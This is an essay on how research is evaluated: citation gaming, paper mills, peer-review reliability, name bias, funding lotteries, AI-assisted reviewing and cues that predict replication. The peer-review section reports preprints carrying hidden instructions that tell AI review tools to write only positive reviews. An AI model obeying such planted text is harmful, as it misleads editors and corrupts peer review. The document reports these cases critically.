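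*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) found that claims in journals outside two standard lists were less robust than those in top journals. They were 13 percentage points less likely to be reproduced, although the margin of error just included zero. Claims in listed journals below the top group did not differ significantly from those in top journals. Journal prestige may therefore give readers reason to be cautious about finance claims in unlisted journals, but it gives them little reason to prefer top journals to other listed ones.

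### How a cue loses its validity

Evaluators who measure a cue's validity on old records assume that people will keep behaving as they did. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Dougherty and Horne think this has happened to citations and impact factors.

Suppose a researcher's citation count is the sum of quality and luck, which are independent and have equal variance. The count then has a correlation of 0.71 with quality. A university starts promoting people by their counts, and researchers find ways to raise them that have nothing to do with quality. If everyone gained the same amount, the ranking would not change, although a fixed pass mark would become too easy. But some people are more willing or able to raise their counts than others. If their gains are independent of quality and luck and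 have twice the variance of quality, the correlation falls to 0.50. If people with weaker work also try harder, so that quality and gains have a correlation of −0.5, it falls to 0.18.

Counts can reward poor methods even when nobody tries to raise their counts. Suppose two laboratories can each test 400 people a year. A fifth of their hypotheses are true, with an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, and both use a one-tailed test at the 5 per cent level. One laboratory runs four studies of 100 people, and the other runs 20 studies of 20.

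| | Four studies of 100 | Twenty studies of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting a true effect | 91% | 38% |
| True findings per year | 0.73 | 1.52 |
| False findings per year | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Share of findings that are false | 18% | 34% |

The second laboratory has 2.6 times as many significant findings to publish. It makes more true discoveries, but also five times as many false ones, and readers cannot tell which are which. A committee that counts papers will prefer this laboratory. In 2016 Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath simulated a population of laboratories in which those that published more were more likely to train the next generation. Methods got worse over time even though no laboratory cheated. Replication slowed the decline but did not stop it.

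### Honest adaptation and manipulation

Researchers who choose popular topics, divide a project into several papers or work with more co-authors are adapting to being judged by counts, and they could describe these choices on an application form without embarrassment. Buying a paper or secretly arranging citations works only if the evaluator does not know about it. Both kinds of behaviour can make counts less valid, but a funder can punish only the hidden kind.

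Australia is a disputed example of honest adaptation. In the 1990s its government began distributing some research money by number of publications. Linda Butler reported in 2003 that output had grown most in journals with the lowest impact. In 2017 Peter van den Besselaar and colleagues re-examined the case and concluded that the impact of Australian research had improved. Even a large change in behaviour may therefore not show whether a rule did harm.

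Self-citation is usually honest, because researchers build on their own work. In a 2019 database of about 100,000 highly cited scientists, the median share of citations that came from the scientists themselves or their co-authors was 12.7 per cent. For at least 250 of them, it was more than half.

Around 2011, Italy introduced rules that made academic promotion depend on bibliometric scores. Alberto Baccini and colleagues measured the share of each country's citations that came from its own authors. After the rules came in, Italy's share rose much faster than those of comparable countries. Many people each citing friendly colleagues a little more often would be enough to cause this.

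Some researchers and journals deliberately raise their citation counts by agreeing to cite one another. In 2013 Thomson Reuters, which then published the impact factor, suspended four Brazilian journals whose articles had cited one another heavily. One editor said that several journals had agreed on the scheme because a government agency judged graduate programmes by the impact factors of the journals they published in. Clarivate left mathematics out of its 2023 list of highly cited researchers. Mathematicians cite relatively few papers, so a small group can push its members to the top by citing one another.

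Researchers can also buy publications and citations. Paper mills are businesses that sell authorship of papers, many of which are fabricated. In 2025 Reese Richardson and colleagues estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every 18 months, compared with every 15 years for all scientific papers. The publisher Hindawi alone retracted more than 8,000 articles in 2023. Another team, posing as a fictional scientist, bought 50 citations for $300.

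### When polished writing stops being a sign of quality

Evaluators who stop using publication and citation counts may look for other signs of good work, but these can also become unreliable. Many journals now ask authors to say whether they will share their data. In a 2022 study, Mirko Gabelica and colleagues asked for the data behind 1,792 biomedical papers that promised to share it on request, and received it for only 122. Promising data is easy, so a promise is a much weaker sign of good work than a data file that anyone can open.

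Keigo Kusumegi, Yian Yin and colleagues reported in *Science* in December 2025 that fluent writing, which used to take skill and time, is becoming an unreliable guide to merit. They used word patterns in preprints to estimate which authors had written with a language model. Among papers with no sign of one, those with more complex prose were more likely to reach a journal or conference. Among papers with signs of one, those with more complex prose were less likely to do so. The method can misclassify papers, and publication is only a rough measure of quality, but a reviewer who is impressed by sophisticated prose may now be favouring the wrong papers.

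In theoretical computer science, a good result has also become a weaker sign that its authors understand it. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in the field. In *Explaining the New Policies*, its 2027 programme committee says that AI tools make it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why they matter. The committee also feared a very large number of submissions. The machine learning conference ICLR had received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 the year before.

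STOC responded by limiting authors to five submissions each, publishing every submission and ending anonymity, partly so that authors would stand behind their work. Authors and reviewers may use language models if they disclose it. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video of an author explaining it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk, and tell reviewers to ignore production quality. The organisers still received 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years.

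The video brings back something that reviewers used to infer from the paper. How useful it is depends on the criterion. STOC wants a conference where people can discuss their work, which is harder when speakers cannot explain their proofs. But the instructions also let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits, and a badly explained proof can still be correct. Authors will probably learn to rehearse convincing explanations, so the video may lose its value too. The committee describes all the new rules as experiments.

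Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) announced in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* that the conference, which covers fairness in computing, would replace its ban on text written by language models with a duty to disclose substantive use. CVPR, a computer vision conference, has introduced a limit based on track record. Each person may submit only one paper on which no author has had a paper accepted at one of its listed venues. This is another case of an evaluator with too many submissions using past publications to decide who gets attention.

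### Impressions can be gamed too

Defenders of counts can accept most of these criticisms and still ask whether the alternative is better. CoARA puts peer review at the centre of assessment, but people manipulate peer review too. In 2014 the *Journal of Vibration and Control* retracted 60 papers after its publisher discovered a ring of authors who had used false reviewer accounts. In 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 preprints with hidden instructions for AI tools to write only positive reviews.

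Honest reviewers also give inconsistent ratings. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) found that ratings of published papers varied mainly because of differences between judges. Papers in more prestigious journals received slightly higher ratings, but prestige explained less than 1 per cent of the variation. A researcher's score may therefore depend more on the reviewer than on the work, whereas a citation count from one database is the same whoever looks it up.

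Counts also leave a record that anyone can check. An analyst can remove self-citations, look for journals that cite one another unusually often, and recalculate a score after a retraction. The Italian and Brazilian cases came to light because citations are public. Reviewers who favour a friend or a fashionable topic may leave no evidence of it.

A funder could use this record to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose that a bought paper raises an applicant's chance of a $100,000 grant by five percentage points, which is worth $5,000, and that a ban for being caught would cost the applicant $100,000. If the funder catches more than one buyer in 20, buying a paper loses money on average, even if the paper is free. But audits cannot solve honest adaptation, because the laboratory that runs 20 small studies a year has broken no rule.

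## How reviewers combine criteria, and how far they agree

Reviewers have to combine their impressions of the idea, the methods and the applicant into one verdict. In 1982 the psychologist Sandra Scarr compared this to judging wine or perfume. She argued that reviewers weigh many criteria afresh in each case, and that nobody can reduce the result to a sum or a checklist. The sociologist Stefan Hirschauer reached a similar view after studying how journal editors read manuscripts before a meeting. He argued that peers agree on the criteria in general but disagree once they apply them to a particular text. An editor forms a spontaneous impression while reading, then writes down reasons meant to persuade colleagues.

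The opposite view is that reviewers apply the same criteria with the same weights to every proposal, which some writers think impartiality requires. According to Gigerenzer's theory of simple heuristics, reviewers should also need only a few criteria and a simple rule. If this view is right, a short fixed rule should predict reviewers' verdicts well, whereas Scarr and Hirschauer's accounts imply that no fixed rule should.

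### A two-question rule for a referee's verdict

In *How do referees integrate evaluation criteria into their overall judgment*, Hug (2023) tested the two accounts on 474 rating forms from a scheme that funds doctoral students and postdocs in all disciplines. The forms came from 31 referees, with two assessing each of 237 proposals. The referees scored each proposal on 13 criteria, such as the applicant's track record and the feasibility of the project, and gave it an overall score from 1 to 6. Hug counted an overall score of 5 or 6 as "outstanding" and looked for rules that predict this verdict from the 13 scores.

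Hug built the rules on the first referees' forms and tested them on the second referees' forms. The best rule was a fast-and-frugal tree with two questions:

1. Is the applicant's career potential excellent or better? If not, the proposal is not outstanding.
2. Is the method excellent? If so, the proposal is outstanding. If not, it is not.

| Rule | Criteria used per new judgement | Matched first referees | Matched second referees |
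|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, career potential only | 1 | 87% | 82% |
| Tree, career potential and method | 1.4 | 88% | 85% |
| Regression on the same two criteria | 2 | 89% | 85% |
| Regression on all 13 criteria | 13 | 92% | 89% |

Calling every proposal "not outstanding" would have matched 54 per cent of the second referees' 237 verdicts. With the same two criteria, the tree matched 202 of them and the regression 201, or about 85 per cent each. Trees with three to six questions fitted the first referees' verdicts better, at 90 or 91 per cent, but matched only 82 to 84 per cent of the second referees', a slight case of overfitting.

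The regression on all 13 criteria matched about nine more of the referees' verdicts than the two-question tree did, and the tree's errors suggest why. Across all 474 forms the tree made 63 errors, and 49 of these were proposals that it rejected but the referee called outstanding. Referees seem to have let strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another, which the tree does not allow. Hug concluded that most referees use many criteria and add them up in much the same way. This supports the view that reviewers share one rule, but not the claim that the rule is simple.

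We cannot tell from the forms whether the scores or the verdict came first. If Hirschauer is right, a referee may form an overall impression and then fill in 13 scores that justify it. The scores would then predict the verdict very well, and 13 would predict it better than two, because each is another measure of the same impression. Hug acknowledged that data collected while referees are reading would be a better test.

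The study also describes how referees decided without showing that they were right. The analysis includes no outcomes, such as later findings or careers, so a rule that matched every verdict would also repeat every mistake. A funder could not use the tree to avoid reading applications, because somebody still has to judge career potential and method. The tree only suggests that a form with two or three questions would lose little of the information in a form with 13.

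Which criteria matter most seems to depend on the purpose of the grant. Würth, Milzow and Egger analysed 21,902 reviews of 7,139 project proposals to the Swiss National Science Foundation in *Influence of Evaluation Criteria on Overall Assessment in Peer Review*. Reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 6 on three criteria and overall. A one-point higher score for methods and feasibility went with an overall score 0.44 points higher, compared with 0.40 for scientific relevance and 0.22 for track record. Track record counted for more in mathematics, the natural sciences and engineering, and methods counted for more in biology and medicine. In Hug's career scheme, by contrast, the best single guide was career potential.

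Referees who use the same rule can still reach different verdicts, because they may answer its questions differently. Suppose two referees use Hug's tree. Each answers yes to each question for 70 per cent of proposals, and they agree on each question for 80 per cent of proposals. If the two questions are independent, the referees will reach opposite verdicts on 26 per cent of proposals.

### How far reviewers agree

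The usual measure of consistency is reliability, which is the correlation to expect between the scores of two independent reviewers, or two independent panels, judging the same proposals. If one review has a reliability of r, the average of k reviews has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Estimates of r vary greatly between studies:

| Proposals | One reviewer | Three reviewers | Twelve reviewers | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
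|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health research, all eventually funded | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 36 |
| Foundation Dam, Norway | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 14 |
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 8 |
| American biomedical programme, all applications | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 6 |

The first row comes from *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019), in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). At this level of agreement, a funder with 200 applications would need 2,400 reviews to reach a reliability of even 0.5. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator. Forscher and colleagues suspected that reviewers were counting publications and grants, which produces agreement whether or not the counts are a good guide to the project.

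Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, copied the NIH procedure with 43 reviewers and 25 applications and found no agreement among them. The reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. Elizabeth Pier explained in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each reviewer was consistent, but that three weaknesses might count against an application much more with one reviewer than with another. This conflicts with Hug's finding that referees mostly share a rule. Hug's referees belonged to a small, stable pool and knew their form well, which may explain part of the difference.

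Discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, a set of slides on the same project, Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards it was 0.67 among members of the same panel, but −0.05 between panels. A panel may therefore agree only because its members persuaded each other.

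Both American studies used only proposals that NIH eventually funded, and reviewers will find it harder to tell such proposals apart. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, examined this effect using 72 applications to one biomedical programme, each scored by three reviewers. Reliability across the whole set was 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the estimation method. When they kept only the best-scoring fifth or less, estimates were often close to zero. Pier's result therefore does not show that reviewers cannot tell good applications from bad ones, but it is relevant to funders with money for one application in ten, who mostly have to choose among good ones.

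The largest study, *Why do reviewers disagree* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), used 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29, and that of an application's average score was 0.50 to 0.65. Two panels whose scores correlate at 0.5, each choosing 20 of 200 applications, would share only six or seven choices. Subject experts disagreed about 15 per cent more than other reviewers, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

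Hesselberg and colleagues also found that stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, and concluded that reviewers' own habits matter little. Their measure cannot support so strong a conclusion, because it records how far a review lies from the average for its application but not in which direction. If half of all reviewers always scored a point too high and the other half a point too low, their habits would cause all the disagreement, but the measure would show hardly any difference between reviewers because they would all typically be about equally far from the average.

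High agreement can also mislead. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among reviewers of European Union fellowship and training proposals. Reviewers who give nearly every proposal a 4 or 5 out of 5 will agree closely, but their scores will hardly help anyone choose between proposals.

### The same paper before two committees

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report the result for 166 papers. The committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26 per cent. One committee accepted 43 papers in all, and the other rejected 21 of those. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment in 2021,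 when the conference had more than five times as many submissions. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 per cent, and one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, as in 2014.

Two committees that each accepted 22.7 per cent of papers at random would disagree on 35 per cent, so the real committees did better than chance but were far from consistent. The observed disagreement rate of 23 per cent is slightly too low, because it counts 118 withdrawn papers as agreements. Their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews, and a withdrawal removed both copies. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 27 per cent, against 39 per cent by chance. Both committees would probably have rejected many of the withdrawn papers, so the fair figure lies between 23 and 27 per cent.

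Agreement was lowest on the top papers. One committee picked 29 of the papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, and only three were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that accepting fewer papers would make the decisions more arbitrary, while accepting somewhat more would do little harm.

Reviewers agree more often about weak work than strong work, partly because they reject more than they accept, which makes agreement on rejections more likely by chance. Several researchers conclude from results like these that reviewers recognise weak work better. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 per cent of the top ones. If each reviewer favoured a quarter of the applications at random, a second reviewer would confirm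 75 per cent of the first one's rejections and only 25 per cent of the approvals. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the second committee overturned 51 per cent of acceptances and 15 per cent of rejections, compared with 77 and 23 per cent expected by chance. Both rates are about 35 per cent lower than chance, so the committees were no better at spotting weak papers than strong ones.

Cortes and Lawrence have better evidence because they compared reviewers' scores with citations seven years later. Scores for the 414 accepted papers had no significant correlation with citations. Among the rejected papers that they could trace to another outlet, those with higher scores did tend to have more citations. Citations are only a cue to importance, and scores vary less among accepted papers, which weakens any correlation.

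They also estimated that, after removing each reviewer's general harshness or leniency, about half the variation in scores came from qualities that reviewers saw in common and half from individual reviewers' opinions of the paper. They warned against treating consistency as the goal, because two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly but make the same mistakes. When errors are unavoidable, inconsistent ones at least do not keep excluding the same kind of work.

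### How an author's name changes the verdict

Reviewers can make a consistent error when they judge a paper's quality by its author's reputation. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, measured this effect with a finance paper by two researchers at the same university, the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, who was early in his career and had 42 citations. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and Huber's team randomly varied which author's name the reviewers saw. The main comparison covers 313 reviewers who learned the name, if any, only after accepting the invitation.

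| Name on the paper | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher ratings on all six questions about the paper, including whether its data supported its conclusions.

Editors ask for reviews to learn something they can't infer from the author's name. These reviewers' reliance on the name didn't help with that, although defenders of the recognition heuristic might call it sensible, since a laureate's papers may well be better on average. When a funding panel scores an applicant's track record separately, reviewers who also let that record raise their scores for the method count it twice.

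The experiment used a single paper, and the reviewers knew that their reports were part of a study, though not what it was about. Reviewers who agreed after an invitation naming Inoua were milder than those who had received an anonymous invitation. This offset part of the disadvantage, so anonymity might help an unknown author less in practice than the table suggests.

The journal *Functional Ecology* ran a randomised trial with real submissions from 2019. *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* (2022) reports that papers from richer and more English-proficient countries did much better than others when reviewers knew who the authors were, and about as well as others when reviewers did not. Hiding names made no difference to the gap between men and women. A reanalysis, *Editors Are Biased Too* (2024), found that editors were also more likely to invite a revision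 of a high-scoring paper if its first author was a man from a highly developed country, so hiding names from reviewers alone may not be enough. Such randomised trials are scarce, and according to *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review*, those that exist often cover one journal or conference and can reach incompatible conclusions.

A funder cannot hide names completely if it wants to judge the applicant as well as the project. It could ask reviewers to score an anonymous description of the project before showing them the applicant's record.

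### Drawing lots above a threshold

If reviewers cannot tell the good proposals apart, a funder can choose among them at random. Forscher and colleagues suggested a lottery among all proposals above a threshold of methodological soundness. Pier and her co-authors recommended much the same, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*. Some funders already use lotteries. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has drawn lots for one type of grant since 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots between proposals that its panels cannot separate.

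*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes evidence that review scores predict a grant's success poorly except among the very best scores. In an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations, but a reanalysis found that this difference came almost entirely from the best 2 per cent of scores. When two grants scored in the top 20 per cent, the one with the better score was more successful only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. NIH usually has to set its funding cutoff in this range, between the top 10 and the top 20 per cent. Even the success of the best 2 per cent may partly reflect the researchers' fame (the Matthew effect).

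Noisy scores alone do not justify a lottery, however. Suppose that a funder has 200 applications and 20 grants, that quality follows a bell curve, and that reviewers' errors are pure chance. The table gives the average quality of the funded projects, in standard deviations above the average application:

| Method | Scores with reliability 0.5 | Scores with reliability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fund the 20 with the highest scores | 1.24 | 0.78 |
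| Fund the top ten, then draw ten from the next 20 | 1.19 | 0.75 |
| Draw 20 from the top 60 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Draw 20 from all 200 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking beats the lottery in both columns because even a poor score carries some information, which a lottery ignores. If scores above the threshold carried no information, as the reanalysis nearly suggests, the two methods would do equally well. Using a lottery only for borderline cases worsens the results very little either way.

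The case for lotteries has to rest on other benefits. They save time, because checking whether a proposal is sound is quicker than ranking it against 60 others. Famous names and familiar topics also have no advantage among the proposals that enter the draw. Finally, a lottery gives the funder a fair way to find out what its money achieved. If it draws 20 winners from 60 sound proposals, it can later compare them with the 40 losers, who differ from them only by luck.

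The draw does not remove bias from the threshold decision about which proposals enter it. If reviewers rejected proposals at the rates Huber and colleagues found, a famous applicant would enter the draw 77 per cent of the time and an unknown one with the same proposal 35 per cent of the time. Applicants would also have less reason to improve a proposal that already passes, and more reason to submit several. If each sound proposal had a one-in-three chance, someone who submitted three would have a 70 per cent chance of winning at least once, so the funder would need to limit the number of proposals per person.

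Trials of lotteries can measure costs, and who applies and wins, much sooner than they can measure scientific results. Suppose that findings replicate for 50 per cent of the projects chosen by one method and 60 per cent of those chosen by the other. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, a trial would need about 390 projects chosen by each method. A funder that awarded 20 grants a year, half of them by lot, would take 39 years to fund that many.

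### Language models as reviewers

Averaging reviews by the same language model does not remove the biases they share. One model therefore does not fully solve the problem of needing many reviewers, even though it can write a dozen reviews for little more than the cost of one.

In 2023 Weixin Liang, James Zou and colleagues compared GPT-4's comments on several thousand papers with those of human reviewers. For papers from *Nature* journals, 31 per cent of GPT-4's points overlapped with a human reviewer's, about the same as the 29 per cent overlap between two human reviewers. For papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR, the figures were 39 and 35 per cent. GPT-4 often asked for tests on more data sets and seldom criticised the design of a method in depth.

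Comparing a model's scores with human reviews cannot show whether the model judges better than people do, just as agreement with a panel could not show this for citation counts. By the same calculation, even a perfect judge's scores would correlate at only 0.5 with a human review that has a reliability of 0.25. A model whose scores correlated at 0.4 with such a review might be a nearly perfect judge, or it might share the reviewers' bias towards famous names.

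AI-assisted reviews have already affected decisions. Giuseppe Russo Latona, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues estimated that reviewers used AI to help write at least 16 per cent of the reviews for ICLR's 2024 conference. When an AI-assisted review and an unassisted review of the same paper gave different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher in 53 per cent of cases. Borderline papers with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one. The researchers used a detector to identify AI-written text, and matched papers instead of assigning reviews at random, so part of the difference may have another cause.

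Models also tend to favour text written by models. In 2025 Walter Laurito, Jan Kulveit and colleagues asked several language models, including GPT-4, to choose between pairs of items, among them academic papers, with one item in each pair described by a person and the other by a model. The models tended to choose the item that a model had described. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested much newer models on tasks from its own work and found that they also preferred their own output to better human work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

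Those tasks were not peer reviews, but a funder that used a model to score applications could introduce the same bias, and would then reward applicants who had used a similar model to write theirs. The funder could test for this by having a model rewrite some old applications without changing the science, and checking whether the scores go up.

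## Which simple signs predict that a finding will replicate

Several large projects have repeated hundreds of published studies, so a funder can take any sign, such as a small p-value, and count how often findings with that sign replicated. This avoids comparing one opinion with another, as a funder does when it checks reviewers against other reviewers or citation counts against a panel.

Replication doesn't show that a finding is important, since a trivial result can recur every time. It also doesn't reveal errors that each new team repeats. If a questionnaire meant to measure ambition really measures mood, everyone who uses it will get the same misleading result. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* compared published claims about how drugs affect genes with later large-scale experiments. Claims from research communities that shared authors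 and methods held up less often than claims from more independent teams.

Whether a finding counts as replicated also depends on how researchers define success. Usually they require the new study to find a significant effect in the same direction. By that test, Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, replicated 49 per cent of 164 papers. They also applied 12 other tests, and the success rate ranged from 29 to 75 per cent. The highest rate came from pooling the old and new data, which includes the original result in the evidence used to check it. The lowest came from checking whether the original effect lay within the new study's margin of error, a test that a real but exaggerated effect can fail. A replication is also never an exact copy. If a 2009 study of political behaviour used President Obama as its example, a team repeating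 it today has to decide whether to use him or the current president.

### The chance that a significant result is true

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, argued that the chance that a significant result is true depends on which hypotheses a field tests and how well it tests them. Let R be the number of true hypotheses for every false one, known as the prior odds. Power is the chance of a significant result when the hypothesis is true, and the significance level α is the chance of one when it is false. Then

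chance that a significant result is true = (power × R) / (power × R + α).

This is the positive predictive value, a term from medical testing. Suppose a field tests 1,000 hypotheses and 200 are true, so R is 200/800, or 0.25. At a significance level of 0.05, 40 of the 800 false hypotheses will give a significant result. If power is 0.8, 160 of the 200 true hypotheses will also give one, and 80 per cent of the significant results will be true. If power is 0.2, only 40 of the true hypotheses will give a significant result, and the share falls to 50 per cent. In a field with one true hypothesis for every 100 false ones, only 14 per cent of significant results will be true, even with a power of 0.8.

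The formula assumes that researchers report whatever they find. Ioannidis added a term, u, for the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers turn into positive findings, for instance by trying several analyses and reporting the best. If u is 0.1, the 80 per cent in the example falls to 59 and the 50 per cent to 33. Larger samples cannot solve this problem, because even perfect tests could not raise the chance that a positive finding is true above R/(R + u), as Ioannidis (2007) later noted. In this example, that limit is 71 per cent.

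In a comment on the 2005 paper, Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected that the model greatly understates the evidence that a study can provide. Ioannidis replied that the formula works with any significance level. But a reader who knows the exact p-value can do better than either version, by comparing how often a study would produce that p-value if the hypothesis were true and if it were false. Multiplying the ratio by R gives the odds that the finding is true. With R at 0.25 and no bias, the chances are:

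| Result | Power 20% | Power 80% | Power 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any p-value below 0.05 | 50% | 80% | 83% |
| Exactly 0.05 | 38% | 37% | 5% |
| Exactly 0.005 | 61% | 87% | 68% |
| Exactly 0.001 | 73% | 96% | 94% |

A finding with a p-value of exactly 0.05 is more likely to be false than true in every column. A study with 99 per cent power will nearly always produce a much smaller p-value if the hypothesis is true, so a borderline result from such a study is strong evidence against the finding.

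The formula therefore implies that a reader should look at the p-value, the study's power, and how plausible the claim was beforehand. Sample size is the most visible sign of power, and readers who believe in the law of small numbers will give it too little weight. But the table shows that a large sample makes only a very small p-value more convincing, and makes a borderline one less so.

*Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* describes the criticism that Ioannidis assumed too few true hypotheses. His model also treats each hypothesis as either true or false, while real effects come in all sizes. A real effect may be too small for a replication to detect.

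If 80 per cent of a set of findings are true and each replication has 90 per cent power, just over 72 per cent will replicate. Readers can still learn a lot from a replication, as Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) argued in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*. If a finding has an even chance of being true, one successful replication with 90 per cent power raises that chance to 97 per cent, and one failure lowers it to 9 per cent.

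### What happened when researchers repeated the studies

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported on repeats of studies that three psychology journals had published in 2008. Of 97 significant findings, 36 per cent replicated. The rate was 63 per cent for the 32 findings with an original p-value below 0.001, 26 per cent for the 23 between 0.02 and 0.04, and 18 per cent for the 11 above 0.04. Findings between 0.001 and 0.02 replicated only about a fifth of the time, no more often than those above 0.02, so in this project the p-value was mainly useful for identifying the very strong results below 0.001.

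Replication teams usually choose their sample size based on the reported effect, which is often exaggerated. In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues allowed for this when they repeated 21 experiments from *Science* and *Nature*. They first collected enough data to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect three quarters as large as the original. If a finding did not replicate, they collected enough additional data to detect an effect half as large as the original. Thirteen of the 21 findings replicated.

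Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled 103 findings from these two projects and two others in psychology and economics. They divided the findings at a p-value of 0.005, because papers often report only that p is below some threshold. Findings at or below 0.005 replicated 74 per cent of the time, and those above it 28 per cent. *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021), a post on the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's blog Replication Index, gives slightly different counts for the same data, with 35 of 49 replicating at or below 0.005 and 15 of 54 above it.

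To calculate the cue's validity from these counts, we pair each finding that replicated with each one that did not. The two p-values fall on different sides of 0.005 in 59 per cent of pairs. In 87 per cent of those pairs, the finding with the smaller p-value is the one that replicated, so the cue's validity is 87 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the funder's pilot-study cue. Someone who used the p-value cue when it distinguished the two findings, and guessed when it did not, would be right in 72 per cent of all pairs.

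The cut-off of 0.005 came from a proposal for a stricter standard of significance, so nobody chose it to fit these findings. Schimmack gives a reason for a cut-off near this value. Suppose a study has 50 per cent power, so that its test statistic z exceeds 1.96, the threshold for significance, half the time. If journals publish only the significant results, the median published z is 1.96 + 0.67 = 2.63, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.0084. A larger published p-value suggests that the study would have less than an even chance of a significant result if it were run again. The 0.0084 cut-off was right for 71 of the 103 findings, and the 0.005 cut-off was right for 74.

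A single study's p-value can mislead when other studies of the same effect exist. One project tried to replicate a finding about how the order of survey questions affects people's reports of life satisfaction, and the replication failed. Forecasters had given it a 72 per cent chance of success, even though a 2005 meta-analysis had already found a much smaller effect than the original study reported.

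### Lay readers, researchers and betting markets

People can judge plausibility without statistics. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology whether 27 findings would replicate. The 123 who read only a short description were right 59 per cent of the time. The other 110 also learned how strong the original evidence was, and were right 67 per cent of the time. A p-value largely measures the strength of the evidence, so the extra eight percentage points came from a cue close to the one in the simple rule.

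In the four projects that Gordon and colleagues pooled, researchers first stated the probability that each finding would replicate, then traded contracts that paid one token if it did and nothing if it did not. Someone who thinks the chance is 70 per cent expects to gain by buying at any price below 0.7 tokens, so the final price is a rough collective forecast. Participants could exchange their tokens for money afterwards.

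If a price of 0.50 or more counts as a forecast of success, the markets were right for 73 per cent of the findings and the survey averages for 66 per cent. That difference could be due to chance, although the markets' average error was clearly smaller. Both methods were too optimistic. The average price was 0.63, but only 49 per cent of the findings replicated. Low prices were much more reliable than high ones. Of the 31 findings priced below 0.50, 28 failed to replicate, while 47 of the 72 priced at 0.50 or more replicated.

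A forecaster can also score well by always predicting the same outcome if most results go that way. On the 40 findings from the Open Science Collaboration's project, the prediction markets were right 28 times, and someone who bet on failure every time would have been right 25 times. Replication Index's *Prediction Markets of Replicability* concludes that the markets did not do significantly better than always betting on failure.

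Researchers forecast much less accurately without an original result to look at. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, 39 researchers forecast tests of 22 new hypotheses, and the markets and surveys were each right only half the time. The number of tests was small, but the study notes that these forecasters, unlike those in other studies, had no original p-value. A funding panel also has no original result to look at when it judges a proposal for something new.

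Experience also mattered less than researchers expected. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) compared undergraduates with a group made up mostly of doctoral students and early-career researchers. Participants estimated the chance that a claim would replicate, discussed their estimates and reasons in groups, and then revised their estimates. They judged 100 claims, for which the researchers obtained 29 high-powered replications. The undergraduates' final estimates were on the right side of 50 per cent for 69 per cent of the claims, compared with 61 per cent for the experienced group. Scores on a statistics quiz did not predict accuracy. Most participants were not experts in the papers' subjects, so the study does not show that specialist knowledge is useless.

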